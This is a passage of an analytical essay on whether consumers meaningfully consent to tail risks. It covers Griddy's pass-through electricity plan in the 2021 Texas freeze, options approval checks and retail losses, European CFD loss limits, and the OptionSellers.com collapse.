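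A loan officer works for the lender. Brokers often had a reason to favour the lender too, because before 2011 American lenders commonly paid them more for arranging a loan at a higher rate than the borrower could have got. Federal rules now forbid pay that depends on the loan's terms and forbid brokers from steering borrowers to a worse loan to earn more. Brokers still usually get paid only if the borrower takes a loan, so they have little reason to dwell on a payment that might discourage the borrower from taking one. American states differ on whether a broker owes the borrower an agent's duty of loyalty, but many borrowers probably assume their broker does.

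A mortgage broker has much less power than an agent who can sign contracts, because the borrower must approve the loan herself. That approval protects her less than it seems to if she signs whatever the broker recommends. She could get more protection by giving the broker a dollar limit, such as a payment that can never exceed $1,100. The loan with a five-point lifetime cap would break this limit, since its payment could reach $1,359, but a similar loan with a two-point cap would meet it, with a maximum payment of $1,039. She could set the limit from her own budget without knowing what an index or a margin is, though she would still need a way to check that the broker had kept to it.

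## Whether a disclosed worst case is enough, as tested by Griddy

A mortgage borrower with a lifetime cap can learn her highest payment before she signs, and she usually has years to refinance before she owes it. Customers of Griddy, a Texas electricity retailer, could also look up the highest price they might pay. But when power reached that price in February 2021, many couldn't switch to another retailer, and some owed thousands of dollars within a week.

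Griddy is a partial comparison for agents because customers delegated only payment to it. It charged their cards and bank accounts automatically.

### What Griddy sold

Griddy charged $9.99 a month and passed on the wholesale price of electricity without a mark-up. That price could change every five minutes, and an app showed customers the current price and sent them alerts. Griddy's fee didn't depend on the price of power, so it gained nothing from a price spike but had little direct reason to protect customers from one.

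Most of the time the plan was a good deal. Texas Monthly (2021) put the average saving at about 13% per kilowatt-hour. A household that used 40 kilowatt-hours a day and would otherwise have paid 10 cents for each would have saved about $190 a year.

Griddy was fairly open about the risk, and few consumer contracts describe their worst case as clearly. It told customers on its website that prices could spike in winter storms and that the highest possible price was $9 per kilowatt-hour, "which has only ever happened 0.005% of the time" (quoted by the law professor William Boyd in Legal Planet's *Getting Down to the Nitty Griddy*).

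### The storm of February 2021

In early February, Griddy's customers were paying about 5 or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and at times the market paid them to use power at night. Then a severe freeze raised demand for heating and shut down power plants, and the price passed $1. On Saturday, February 13, Griddy urged all 29,000 of its customers to switch to another company. Its chief executive, Michael Fallquist, called this one of the hardest decisions the company had ever made, according to Electricity Forum's *Electricity retailer Griddy's unusual plea to Texas customers*.

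On Monday the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, ordered the wholesale price raised to its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, or $9 per kilowatt-hour. The average price was $35 per megawatt-hour. The commission wanted to give power plants a strong incentive to produce more, and ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, kept the price at the cap for most of the week.

Texans can normally change electricity company whenever they like, but most retailers were refusing new customers because they stood to lose money on them. A retailer charging 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would have collected $4 a day from a household using 40 kilowatt-hours, and might have had to buy that power for $360. One Griddy customer, an energy trader by profession, tried to switch over the long weekend and couldn't find a company that would take him before Wednesday.

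The Star-Telegram's *'We were trapped'* describes other obstacles to leaving. Michelle Squires said she couldn't leave until she had paid her whole balance of over $4,000. Griddy offered payment plans, but a rancher who accepted one had to stay with the company for the five months it lasted. One woman said she never received the warning to switch, and another said Griddy often recommended companies that weren't accepting customers. For people in Squires's position, each day at the cap added to the balance they had to pay before they could leave.

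Krystle LeMay owed more than $1,000 for a 586-square-foot apartment, although she was away during the storm. The rancher, Roland Whitaker, owed nearly $15,000 for his house and barn. People who contact a newspaper probably have larger bills than most. *Griddy Offers to Cancel Texas Power Bills If Customers Don't Sue* (Church, 2021) reports that the judge at the first bankruptcy hearing put the average storm bill at about $1,100. Some news stories described the bills as 300 times normal, but that figure fits the increase in the price of electricity better than the increase in bills. One woman who sued over a $9,546 charge said it was 40 times her usual bill.

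### From a maximum price to a maximum bill

Griddy had disclosed a maximum price, but a customer's loss also depends on how much power she uses and how long the price stays high. At the cap of $9 per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 40 kilowatt-hours a day pays $360 a day. The table shows how the loss grows with duration for this household and for a large house with electric heating.

| Time at $9 per kilowatt-hour | Cost at 40 kWh a day | Cost at 100 kWh a day |
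|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes (0.005% of a year) | $7 | $16 |
| 1 day | $360 | $900 |
| 87.5 hours | $1,313 | $3,281 |
| 30 days | $10,800 | $27,000 |

A customer who worked through the figures on Griddy's website would have expected to pay about $7 a year at the maximum price, which is little compared with a saving of $190. But the price stayed at the cap for 87.5 hours between February 15 and 19, according to Griddy's bankruptcy papers, quoted in Petition's *New Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Filing*. A home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly the average, would have owed about $1,090 for those hours, very close to the judge's figure.

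*Hedging households against extreme electricity prices* (Brandkamp, 2025) gives a shorter time at the cap, a little over 64 hours. That would still have cost the household using 40 kilowatt-hours a day about $960.

A warning based on the customer's own use, such as "Your bill could reach $10,800 in a month", would have been much harder to ignore than "$9/kWh", although it contains almost the same information. That figure would still be too low for someone who uses more heating in a freeze.

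### Why the past frequency misled people

The 0.005% figure was accurate. According to Griddy's bankruptcy papers, the price had been at the cap for a total of 3 hours since 2015, or about half an hour a year. The storm then kept it there for 87.5 hours, 29 times as long as in the previous six years combined.

Expensive hours tend to come together, because a shortage caused by a freeze can last as long as the freeze. Describing them as a percentage of time makes them sound scattered over the years. To estimate the risk, a customer would need to know how often such storms happen, and six years of prices contain very little information about that. If a storm like this comes once in 20 years, the chance of going six years without one is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Griddy's record would therefore have been unsurprising whether such storms came once in 20 years or never. The record also left out 2011,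 when a freeze forced rolling blackouts in Texas.

Customers also couldn't have used past prices, even from a much longer record, to predict reliably what officials would do in an emergency. The commission ordered the price to the cap, and ERCOT decided how long to keep it there.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

On February 21 the commission temporarily stopped companies from disconnecting customers who hadn't paid. Five days later, according to ERCOT's *Market Participant Mass Transition Event* (2021), ERCOT expelled Griddy from the market for missing its own payments and began moving its remaining customers to other retailers. The transfer took all of them off Griddy, but it came a week after prices had fallen.

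Texas sued Griddy at the end of February. According to The Texas Tribune, the state claimed that Griddy understood the risk to its customers and misled them in its marketing. The state also criticized the company for withdrawing money from customers' accounts as charges accumulated. Griddy denied the claims. It filed for bankruptcy on March 15 and offered to cancel unpaid bills if customers gave up their right to sue. The Texas Attorney General said this would release about 24,000 people from a total of $29.1 million in unpaid bills.

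Judge Marvin Isgur approved the plan and a settlement with the state on July 7. He called the bills enormous but said they "were driven not by Griddy, but by others", according to Bloomberg Law's *Griddy Energy Approved to End Bankruptcy, Cancel Customer Bills* (2021). Griddy admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether it had misled anyone, so the outcome is not a legal ruling on whether its disclosure was good enough.

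Most customers didn't need to do anything to have their debts cancelled. Stretto's *Important Information for Customers*, a notice from the firm handling claims, gave them until September 5 to opt out. Anyone who opted out kept the right to sue but still owed the money. Silence therefore counted as agreement to give up the right to sue, which seems reasonable because most people with unpaid bills were better off.

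Customers who had already paid did worse. They had to file a claim by July 19, which did not guarantee a refund because Griddy was bankrupt, with listed assets of $1 million to $10 million and debts of $10 million to $50 million. Griddy had automatically charged all but $700 of Brenda Baskett's $7,300 bill to her credit card, according to The Texas Tribune's *Griddy Energy customers may be off the hook for exorbitant energy bills*. Two customers with the same contract and the same bill could end up thousands of dollars apart because only one card payment had gone through.

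The settlement also set rules for Griddy's advertising if it ever sold power again. *Order (A) Approving and Authorizing Debtor to Enter into Settlement Agreement* (United States Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2021) required Griddy to disclose clearly how likely price increases were and how large they could be, "based on historic pricing information". In January 2021, a disclosure based on past prices would have given the same 0.005%. Griddy would also have had to warn in all its marketing that prices could rise to the cap in severe weather. This requirement is better because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the odds, but Griddy's website had already come close to meeting it. Neither requirement would have told customers what their bill might be or that they might be unable to switch.

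### Whether customers lost money overall

Griddy said it had saved its customers more than $17 million since 2017. Divided among 29,000 people, this is about $590 each, or roughly half the average storm bill. So in one week, an average customer could have lost everything she had saved by using Griddy and another $500.

The comparison is rough. The savings figure comes from Griddy and probably includes people who left before the storm. A customer who joined in 2017 could have saved far more than $590, while one who joined in January 2021 had saved almost nothing. Even a fixed-rate customer would have paid something for power that week, so not all of the $1,100 was an extra cost. Griddy also eventually cancelled most of the unpaid bills, so many customers lost much less than they were billed.

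Over a longer period, the plan might still have been cheaper on average. The household that saved $190 a year and owed $1,313 for the storm would break even if such a storm came once in seven years. If it came once in 20 years, the household would save about $3,800 between storms, well over what it owed. That is a decent argument for the plan, but only for people who could pay $1,313 at short notice. Squires couldn't pay her $4,000 bill, and savings spread over the next 20 years wouldn't have helped her.

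Other people also bore part of the risk. Griddy owed ERCOT about $29 million, a debt it disputed and couldn't have paid in full. By March 1, retailers and others had underpaid ERCOT by $2.5 billion, and other companies and their customers might have to cover the gap. Fixed-rate customers also faced some risk, because some of their suppliers had to buy power at the same prices and went bankrupt.

### Agreeing to a price without a way out

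A defender of free choice could say that Griddy's customers got what they signed up for. Griddy told them the maximum price, and they could have chosen a fixed rate, as most Texans did. People also consent to many things they can't leave halfway through, such as a flight.

But a passenger knows before she boards that she can't get off and roughly how long the flight will take. Griddy's customers had good reason to think they could leave at any time, which made the $9 price look much safer. The worst case depends as much on how long it takes to leave as on the price. Someone who expects to be able to switch within a day is accepting a worst case of about $360. If switching takes 87.5 hours, she is accepting $1,313, and if it takes a month, $10,800.

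Customers were also least likely to be able to leave Griddy when they needed to. The high price that made them want to leave also made other retailers unwilling to take them. They couldn't easily avoid that price by using less power either because, as Boyd points out, most people had little choice but to keep using electricity in such cold.

There is little evidence about how many customers understood any of this. LeMay said she hadn't known the price could rise so fast or so high, or stay high for so long, and would never have joined if she had. Whitaker said he didn't quite understand how the plan worked. But another customer, Amanda Sicard, blamed the regulators and chose to stay with Griddy. Nobody appears to have surveyed customers before the storm, when their answers would have been most useful.

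The energy trader presumably understood wholesale prices very well, and he still couldn't switch retailers. If he had known that other retailers might stop taking new customers, and could afford a week at the cap, it seems fair to hold him to his choice, because he would have accepted the risk of being unable to leave as well as the price. A customer who knew only about the $9 cap had agreed to much less. Disclosing a maximum price is therefore not enough for meaningful consent when the customer is relying on being able to leave.

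### Whether the regulators were to blame

Griddy argued that its plan was sound and that officials had broken the market. In its bankruptcy papers, it blamed the commission for ordering the price to $9,000 and ERCOT for keeping it there for 32 hours after the emergency blackouts had ended. The market's official monitor agreed that the price should have come down sooner and estimated that the delay overcharged power companies by $16 billion.

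If the high price had ended 32 hours earlier, it would have stayed at the cap for 55.5 hours. The household using 40 kilowatt-hours a day would have owed about $833 instead of $1,313. The delay accounts for a little over a third of the $1,313, and the rest would still have shocked someone who expected to pay $7 a year.

Griddy's complaint about the original order could account for much more of the bill, but it is less convincing as a defence. Brandkamp notes that regulators in many power markets set very high prices when demand exceeds supply. A company whose whole business was passing on the market price should have expected this, even if the duration surprised it. Griddy's co-founder Gregory Craig said no retailer or consumer should have to forecast such extreme circumstances. If he was right that an electricity company couldn't foresee this, its customers had even less chance of judging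 the risk they were taking.

### The ban in HB 16

In March 2021 Texas legislators considered HB 16, a bill to ban household electricity plans that pass wholesale prices straight through to customers. *Prohibiting wholesale indexed products for residential electric customers* (2021), the House Research Organization's analysis for legislators, summarizes the arguments on each side. Supporters argued that households lack the expertise to handle such volatile prices, and that some customers had to choose between supporting their families and paying the bill. They also cited a concern that these plans discourage retailers from hedging, because the customers bear the risk. Businesses could keep the plans, since supporters thought businesses had more expertise and more reason to study the market.

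Critics replied that people are allowed to buy shares and houses, which are also risky. But they proposed better disclosure and a mandatory cap on each customer's exposure to wholesale prices. Both sides therefore accepted that households needed more than information, but they disagreed about whether a capped plan should remain on sale.

The critics had the better argument if someone could afford to provide the cap, because it would have prevented the ruinous bills and kept the savings in ordinary months. But the committee backed the ban by 11 votes to 1, and nobody testified against it. Supporters included AARP, which represents older Americans, and power companies such as Vistra that compete with retailers like Griddy, so the lack of opposition is weak evidence of what Griddy's customers wanted.

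The Senate extended the ban to small businesses. The sponsor's reason, given in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021), was that such a plan puts "too much risk" on average consumers. The law took effect on September 1, 2021, and Justia's *Retail Competition* (2025) still lists it in the Texas code. The law covers any plan whose price includes a direct pass-through of real-time wholesale prices. The text in FindLaw's *Wholesale Indexed Products Prohibited* (2024) makes no exception for plans with a cap, so the law probably also bans much of what the critics proposed.

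Larger businesses can still buy these plans if they first sign a statement in bold type. The commission's rules, in a copy published by ERCOT (2023), require the customer to state that wholesale prices "may cause my energy bill to be multiple times higher in a month". This is vaguer than what Griddy told households. It doesn't mention the maximum price or a dollar amount, and "multiple times" is a mild description of a price that rose to over 250 times its average. A business could sign it sincerely while expecting its bill to triple at worst.

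### The hedge Griddy was planning

Some of Griddy's defenders think it was about to solve the problem itself. According to a reader's comment on Kiesling's article at Knowledge Problem, a bill-protection product was due to launch on March 1, 2021. Griddy did plan such a product, but the evidence for the date is weaker. Griddy announced a "price lock" for peak periods in a press release of December 7, 2020. The release listed the feature as a priority for "the upcoming months" and gave no launch date, price or level of protection. The consumer group Public Citizen attached the release to a regulatory filing, Slocum's (2021) *Protest of Public Citizen, Inc*.

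The same release announced a network marketing programme to sign up new customers by word of mouth. Before the storm, a neighbour recommending the plan could describe her savings from experience, but she had probably never received a large bill.

Brandkamp's example shows how a good hedge could have protected households from ruinous bills while leaving them a strong reason to save power. A household that normally uses 20 kilowatt-hours a day buys that amount in advance for $4. On a day when the price stays at $9 per kilowatt-hour, it pays only the $4 if it uses exactly 20. If it uses 25, it pays $49, compared with $225 without the hedge. If it uses 15, it sells the other 5 back and earns $41 after subtracting the $4.

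But customers might not have bought the hedge. Using data from 2,159 British households on market-linked prices, Brandkamp estimated that the best hedge was worth as much to them as a 0.3% cut in the price of power in ordinary conditions, and a 19% cut in a simulated event like the Texas storm. Before the storm, a Griddy customer who went by her own experience would have had good reason to think the hedge was a waste of money.

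### What an alarm, a switch or a limit would have changed

Griddy's app already had a price alarm, and two days before the commission's order the company told customers to leave. An alarm could help a household cut its use from 40 kilowatt-hours a day to 20, which would have saved $180 a day, but the household would still have owed $180 a day and might have been dangerously cold. Squires described lying awake for two nights, hearing the heat come on and thinking that she couldn't afford it.

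An automatic switch to a fixed-rate plan would have spared customers from searching for a new company during a storm, but only if another retailer had promised beforehand to take them. No retailer would have volunteered during the crisis, because if all 29,000 customers had used 40 kilowatt-hours a day, supplying them at the cap would have cost about $10.4 million a day. A retailer would have charged for the promise, so a switch that works in a crisis is a kind of insurance. One set to trigger much earlier, such as when forecasters first predicted the freeze, might have been cheaper, but it would sometimes have moved people for no reason.

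A loss limit would have helped the most. With a limit of $500 on the storm bill, the average customer would have owed at least $600 less. The company would have to pay the excess, because a limit that cut off the power at $500 would protect a family's savings but leave them without heat in a deadly freeze.

Griddy would have needed an insurer or a large hedge to pay for this limit. Covering at least $600 for each of 29,000 customers would have cost $17.4 million or more, which is five years of its membership fees. If such a storm came once in 20 years, the protection would have cost an average of about $2.50 per customer a month, and if it came once in seven years, about $7. An insurer that didn't know the odds would have charged more. But even at twice the higher price, the household saving $190 a year would have come out slightly ahead, so the product could have survived with a limit.

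A much cheaper protection would have been a limit on automatic charges. Griddy could have had to ask customers again before taking more than, say, $200 in a week. Customers would still have owed the rest, but they would have kept their cash during the emergency, and most would later have had the unpaid debt cancelled. Some customers improvised this protection by replacing their payment details with $100 gift cards. OPUC, the state office that represents small electricity customers, later advised Griddy's customers to turn off automatic payment, but by then Griddy had already taken thousands of dollars from some of them.

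## Whether approval checks and loss limits protect options traders

Griddy's customers had no loss limit, which would have helped them more than anything else. Options and similar contracts are a better test of such protections. American brokers must approve customers before letting them trade options, and European regulators have capped retail losses on a related product since 2018. Most of this evidence concerns people who didn't understand their contracts. The exception is OptionSellers.com, whose clients let a manager trade for them. Some lost everything in their accounts and still owed money.

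### What an option can cost

An *option* gives its buyer the right to trade something at a fixed price until a set date. A *call* is a right to buy, and a *put* is a right to sell. The buyer, who has a *long* position, pays the seller, who has a *short* position, for this right. When a buyer uses an option, the market's clearing house and the brokers pick a seller, who must carry out the trade. This is called *assignment*.

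Suppose a share costs $50, and a call or a put at $50 costs $2 a share. A standard American contract covers 100 shares, so either option costs $200, and the buyer can't lose more than that. Someone who sells the put receives $200 but may have to pay $5,000 for 100 shares. If the shares are worthless by then, she loses $4,800. Someone who sells the call without owning the shares must buy them at the market price and sell them for $50 each. She loses $9,800 if the share rises to $150 and $24,800 if it rises to $300.

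| Position on a $50 share | Cash at the start | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a call or a put | Pays $200 | $200 |
| Sell a put | Receives $200 | $4,800 |
| Sell a call on 100 shares she owns | Receives $200 | $4,800, if her shares become worthless |
| Sell a put at $50 and buy one at $45 | Receives $120 | $380 |
| Sell a call without owning the shares | Receives $200 | No limit |

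The fourth row is a *spread*, which pairs a sold option with a bought one to limit the loss. Assignment can make a spread look much worse than it is. If the share falls to $30 and the customer has to pay $5,000 for 100 shares, her account may show a debt of thousands of dollars. But she can use the put she bought to sell the same shares for $4,500, so her total loss is only $380 once both trades are complete.

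People who buy options tend to lose small amounts often and occasionally make a large gain. Selling uncovered options is more like the $20 electricity plan. The seller earns a steady income, but a rare loss can wipe out years of it.

### How brokers approve customers

FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers, requires them to check each customer before she trades options. The broker must give her a standard booklet about the risks and ask about her income, wealth, experience and goals. A qualified supervisor then approves or rejects her account. Selling uncovered options requires a stricter check, a minimum account balance and a separate written warning.

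Approval checks restrict options trading based on a customer's wealth and knowledge. Their weaknesses are that the customer supplies most of the answers herself and the broker earns more if she passes.

In June 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the charges. FINRA found that the company had relied on programs it called "option account approval bots", with little supervision. The bots often approved people whose answers were inconsistent or made no sense. Robinhood approved thousands of customers who failed its own criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs.

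A program could reject a 20-year-old who claims 15 years of trading experience more reliably than a busy supervisor could, so automation wasn't necessarily the problem. But someone has to write that rule, and a company that wants more customers has little reason to make it strict.

FINRA also found that Robinhood had misled customers about how much cash they had, whether they were borrowing, and how much they could lose on certain options trades. One customer, who believed he had turned borrowing off, saw an inaccurate negative balance. He took his own life in June 2020. FINRA did not name him, but InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay record $70 million in Finra settlement* notes that the details match the death of Alexander Kearns, who mistakenly thought he had lost about $730,000.

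An approval check happens once, before the first trade, so it can't protect a customer from false information later or guarantee that she can close her positions. Robinhood's app and website shut down on March 2 and 3, 2020, when markets were highly volatile, and some people who couldn't reach their accounts lost tens of thousands of dollars each.

Restrictions on what an account can hold are harder to get wrong. *Consent Order Robinhood Financial LLC* (2023), a later settlement with state regulators, describes a basic options account that lets customers sell calls on shares they own and puts they have the cash to honour. A higher level adds strategies such as spreads. All of these positions have a finite maximum loss, although a customer can face a larger temporary risk if one half of a spread closes before the other. A customer the bots wrongly approved could still lose a lot of money,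 but she was much better protected than if the approval had let her sell uncovered calls.

### What retail traders lose

Robinhood's letter to the SEC gave no figures on customers' losses, but researchers have estimated losses among retail investors. In *Retail Trading in Options and the Rise of the Big Three Wholesalers*, Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya (2022) identified retail trades by looking for those handled by wholesalers, the firms that execute most retail orders. Their data covered all trades in share, fund and index options on 16 American exchanges, according to a summary by The Evidence-Based Investor. Retail investors preferred cheap options expiring within a week, and they lost money on average.

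Part of the cost is hard to see because dealers sell an option for more than they will pay to buy it back. In this study, the gap averaged 12.6%. If the midpoint is $1 a share, the customer pays about $106 for a 100-share contract that she could immediately sell for about $94. Wholesalers also pay brokers for sending them orders, which gives brokers a reason to approve more customers and encourage them to trade.

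*Losing is Optional* (De Silva, So and Smith, 2025) examines options that retail investors bought just before companies announced earnings. These investors lost 5% to 9% on average, and 10% to 14% when the market expected an especially large price move. They overpaid relative to the price move that followed, traded at wide gaps between buying and selling prices, and reacted slowly to the news. Option buyers often lose everything they put in, So told MIT Sloan.

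Suppose someone spends $1,000 on such options before each of 20 announcements, and the average loss is 7%. Her total loss would average $1,400, but she could lose all $20,000 even though no single trade could cost her more than $1,000. She would therefore need a limit on her total losses as well as on each trade.

The largest recent study comes from India. Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, a report for the market regulator SEBI, examined 7.9 million individuals who traded options or futures on shares and share indices in the year to March 2026. They were customers of 15 large brokers and made up about 90% of all individual traders, and 93% of them traded only options. After costs, 87.7% of the whole group lost money, and the average result was a loss of ₹117,000 (roughly $1,200).

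Some traders may have accepted an expected loss for the chance of a big win, so a high share of losers doesn't show that people misunderstood the risk. It is also a poor measure of tail risk, because in a calm year someone who sold uncovered options would probably be among the 12.3% who did not lose money. A warning that most traders lose money could even encourage her, since her results would seem to prove that she was skilled.

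Patankar and Rath's figures are more useful for judging approval checks. Among people who declared an income below ₹500,000, 88% lost money, compared with 81% of those who declared more than ₹10 million. Similarly, 89% of traders under 30 lost money, compared with 81% of those over 60. Patankar and Rath also cite a study of 3,470 day traders in Taiwan's futures market, in which more experience didn't lead to lower losses. A broker that screened for income, age or experience would therefore still admit many people who go on to lose money.

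Wealth tests make more sense as a way to keep out people who can't afford to lose. People with annual incomes below ₹500,000 were about three-quarters of the traders whose income was known, and they had 53% of the losses. That would put their average loss at around ₹83,000, at least a sixth of a year's income.

A limit linked to wealth could be more precise than a yes-or-no check. Over the two years in the study, the 13% of traders who had less than ₹100,000 in shares and share funds but traded more than ₹10 million accounted for 52% of all losses. A cap on trading relative to wealth could therefore affect about half of the losses without restricting most traders. Some of the 13% presumably had savings elsewhere, so a regulator would need a better measure of wealth.

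### What happened after India tightened its rules

Between November 2024 and April 2025, SEBI tried to reduce speculation without barring individuals from the market. It allowed each exchange to offer weekly contracts on only one index, raised the minimum contract size, made buyers pay for their options up front, and required larger deposits on expiry day from people with short positions.

Same-day trading was a particular concern because options that expire within hours are cheap and can become worthless by the afternoon. The day of expiry accounted for 70% of turnover in Indian index options in the year to March 2025 and 59% the following year.

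The number of individual traders fell by 18%, and their total losses also fell, but the average loss per person rose slightly, from ₹113,000 to ₹117,000. Daily turnover in index options, measured by the prices paid for them, fell by 17% at first and then rose well above its earlier level. The government had also raised the tax on these trades in October 2024, and Patankar and Rath don't claim that the new rules caused any of the changes.

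One would expect this pattern from a larger minimum contract, which keeps out people who can afford only a small bet and requires anyone who stays to make a bigger one. If the larger minimum did cause some of the decline, it protected people mainly by keeping them from trading and did little for those who continued.

### Europe's limit on debt

European regulators capped losses more directly for *contracts for difference*, or CFDs, which let a customer gain or lose from a change in an asset's price without owning the asset. She puts down a deposit, called *margin*, worth only part of the asset's value. With €1,000 and leverage of 30 to 1, she can bet on €30,000 of a currency. A 1% fall costs her €300. A sudden 10% fall costs €3,000, so without further protection she would lose her €1,000 and owe another €2,000.

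The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restricted CFDs for retail customers from August 1, 2018. As ESMA (2020) describes, the rules had four main parts:

- Leverage could not exceed 30 to 1 for major currencies, 5 to 1 for individual shares and 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies, with other limits in between.
- The provider had to start closing a customer's positions once her account fell to half the required margin.
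- The customer could not lose more than the money in her CFD account.
- A standard warning had to state what percentage of the provider's retail accounts lost money.

In the currency example, a gradual fall of about 1.7% would reduce the account to €500, and the provider would close the position. If the price jumped by 10% before the provider could act, the customer would lose her €1,000 and the provider would absorb the other €2,000. A jump like this happened in January 2015, when the Swiss central bank stopped holding down the franc and the currency rose so fast that some brokers could not close customers' positions in time.

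The ban on debt makes consent much easier because the customer doesn't have to understand leverage, currency markets or automatic close-outs to know that she can't lose more than she put in. The provider also has a reason to refuse very large positions, because it has to cover any loss beyond that amount.

After the rules took effect, national regulators reported fewer accounts, less trading and lower average costs for customers. Automatic close-outs became less common. Fewer accounts fell below zero, and the shortfalls were smaller.

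According to ESMA, the share of accounts that made money stayed about the same, but trade publications found changes. LeapRate's *ESMA admits* reported that the share fell in the first month compared with a year earlier, while Finance Magnates found that the share of Polish currency traders making a profit rose from about 40% in 2018 to 48% in early 2019. Results over short periods depend heavily on market conditions, so neither change is strong evidence about the rules.

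The effect of the warning is also hard to isolate because regulators introduced it at the same time as the other measures. Patankar and Rath cite an earlier ESMA finding that 74% to 89% of retail CFD accounts typically lost money. That figure is useful, but it doesn't show how much people lose, and a customer can easily believe that she will be one of the winners.

Two studies give better evidence on leverage caps. Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, found that a cap the United States imposed on retail currency trading in 2010 reduced trading volume by 23% and the losses of high-leverage traders by 40%. Pelster (2022), in *The leverage substitution*, compared customers of an international CFD platform who were under the European rules with customers elsewhere. The European customers used less leverage and earned higher, steadier returns, but they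 moved into shares that were about 7% more volatile on average and traded cryptocurrencies more often.

Pelster concludes that the rules were less effective than the drop in leverage suggests. This is true, but for shares, the switch to more volatile ones seems to have undone only a small part of the benefit. If a share typically moves 2% a day, a customer's stake moves 20% at leverage of 10 to 1 and 10% at 5 to 1. If she then picks a share that is 7% more volatile, her stake moves 10.7%, slightly more than half the original 20%.

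The results were less encouraging for customers who had used the most leverage. They did more than others to replace leverage with riskier assets, and their returns didn't improve. As with overdrafts, the protection seems to have worked least well for some of the people who took the most risk.

### Customers who left the protection behind

Some customers could avoid the European limits by asking to be treated as professionals. Under EU law they generally had to meet two of three tests, which covered how often they traded, whether they had more than €500,000 in investments, and whether they had worked in finance. Professional clients lost the retail protections, including the rule that they could not end up owing their broker money.

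National regulators reported an increase in such clients, and Finance Magnates' *ESMA Implies Inspecting Brokers' Pro Clients Practice* described the numbers as substantially higher than a year before. Many of these clients may have understood the trade-off, but none of the three tests checks whether a customer knows how much she could owe. Professional status is therefore much weaker evidence of consent than a customer's correct statement of that amount would be.

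Other customers could move their accounts abroad. LeapRate's *ESMA warns providers selling CFDs to retail clients* reported that some European companies were advertising that customers could move their accounts to a sister company outside the EU. ESMA told the companies not to encourage this. Pelster found traders on internet forums looking for foreign brokers that didn't have to follow the rules.

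These reports don't show how many people left. The fall in European accounts may include some customers who quit trading and others who took the same risks elsewhere. Pelster's analysis can't settle this because it focuses on people who used the same broker before and after the change. The drop in negative balances is therefore good evidence that the rules protected the customers who stayed, but it probably overstates how much the rules reduced losses overall.

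ESMA let the temporary EU-wide rules expire on July 31, 2019, because most national regulators had adopted permanent rules that were at least as strict (ESMA, 2019).

### The end of the $25,000 minimum

For almost 25 years, the United States used a wealth test for frequent traders. Customers generally had to keep $25,000 in a margin account if they used it to open and close positions on the same day at least four times in five business days. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-10* (2026) abolished this minimum from June 4, 2026, though brokers have until October 20, 2027, to switch. The official investor guide *Pattern Day Trader* tells customers to ask their broker how the change affects them.

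Under the new rule, the money a customer must have depends on the positions she holds during the day. This is an improvement in principle, because someone with $5,000 can make small trades as often as she likes, and the test for someone with $30,000 now accounts for the size of her bets.

The new rule is weaker in practice than it could be, because a broker may block trades that exceed the limit but doesn't have to. The broker can instead calculate the shortfall once a day, so a customer might take too large a position at 10 a.m. and lose the money before the broker checks. If she makes a practice of not covering shortfalls promptly and leaves one unpaid for five business days, the broker must stop her from adding to her borrowing or short positions for 90 days, or until she pays. Shortfalls of up to $1,000 or 5% of the account, whichever is less, don't count toward such a practice.

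A margin requirement makes a customer put down more money before she takes a risk, but it doesn't limit her losses. She still owes any loss that exceeds her deposit.

### The collapse of OptionSellers.com

Clients of OptionSellers.com learned this in November 2018. James Cordier's Tampa firm managed their money through individual accounts at the broker INTL FCStone. Because Cordier chose the trades, their case is the closest human precedent for delegated tail risk.

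The firm sold uncovered options on natural gas and oil. Bloomberg's *Founder of Stricken Hedge Fund Promoted Naked Option Selling* reports that Cordier had promoted this approach in articles and a book and told investors it could produce consistent results. According to an account quoted in SteadyOptions' *James Cordier another options selling firm goes bust*, he expected a mild winter and plentiful supplies to keep gas prices down.

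On November 14, gas prices jumped. ChapmanAlbin, whose lawyers represent some of the clients, says in *OptionSellers Investors, Left With Massive Losses Betrayed By INTL FCStone* that the accounts were wiped out in a single day. BloombergQuint's *Wiped-Out Fund Investors Seek to Recoup Losses From Broker* reported that FCStone closed about 300 of them after their balances fell below the required margin.

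The clients' agreements made them responsible for any shortfall. FCStone tried to collect about $35 million from them, or roughly $117,000 per account on average, and said no one owed more than $1.4 million (BloombergQuint's *Broker Seeks $35 Million From Customers of Wiped-Out Fund Manager*).

In a simplified example, a manager with a $100,000 account sells 30 calls on gas with a strike price of $4 a unit. Each call covers a standard American contract of 10,000 units and brings in $1,000, so the account now holds $130,000 in cash. If gas rises to $4.80, the calls cost $8,000 each, or $240,000, and the client owes $110,000. A spending limit would not have stopped the sale, because selling the options brought money in.

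A limit on both the type and the number of trades would have worked. If the manager had sold only 20 calls, and for each one had bought another call with a strike price of $4.50 for $400, the client could have lost at most $88,000, however high the price went. But she would have earned $12,000 in a quiet period instead of $30,000, and some clients might have complained about the lower income before the crash.

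### What the clients had agreed to

The argument for free choice is fairly strong here, because the clients had appointed Cordier, who advertised the method openly, and had signed agreements to cover any shortfall. They included doctors, lawyers and professors, according to a Tampa Bay Times article quoted by the forum user Cloudy. Most would probably have passed an approval check based on wealth or education.

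Even a client who had read Cordier's book and her own agreement couldn't have known how many options he would sell in her name. Under the agreement, this conduct ignorance could lead to unlimited losses. Her statements may have looked fine for years, and once prices jumped it was too late to dismiss him.

FCStone was better placed than the clients to see the danger building, because it held all the accounts and could see that the same manager ran them. ChapmanAlbin accused it of failing to know its customers or their adviser and of having no procedures to prevent the losses. FCStone declined to comment on that claim. Arbitration after the losses was a slow and uncertain substitute for a loss limit. More than a year later, many clients were still in arbitration with the broker, which was contesting their claims, according to the report reposted as *Remember Wall Street's Viral Laughingstock,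 OptionSeller.com?*.

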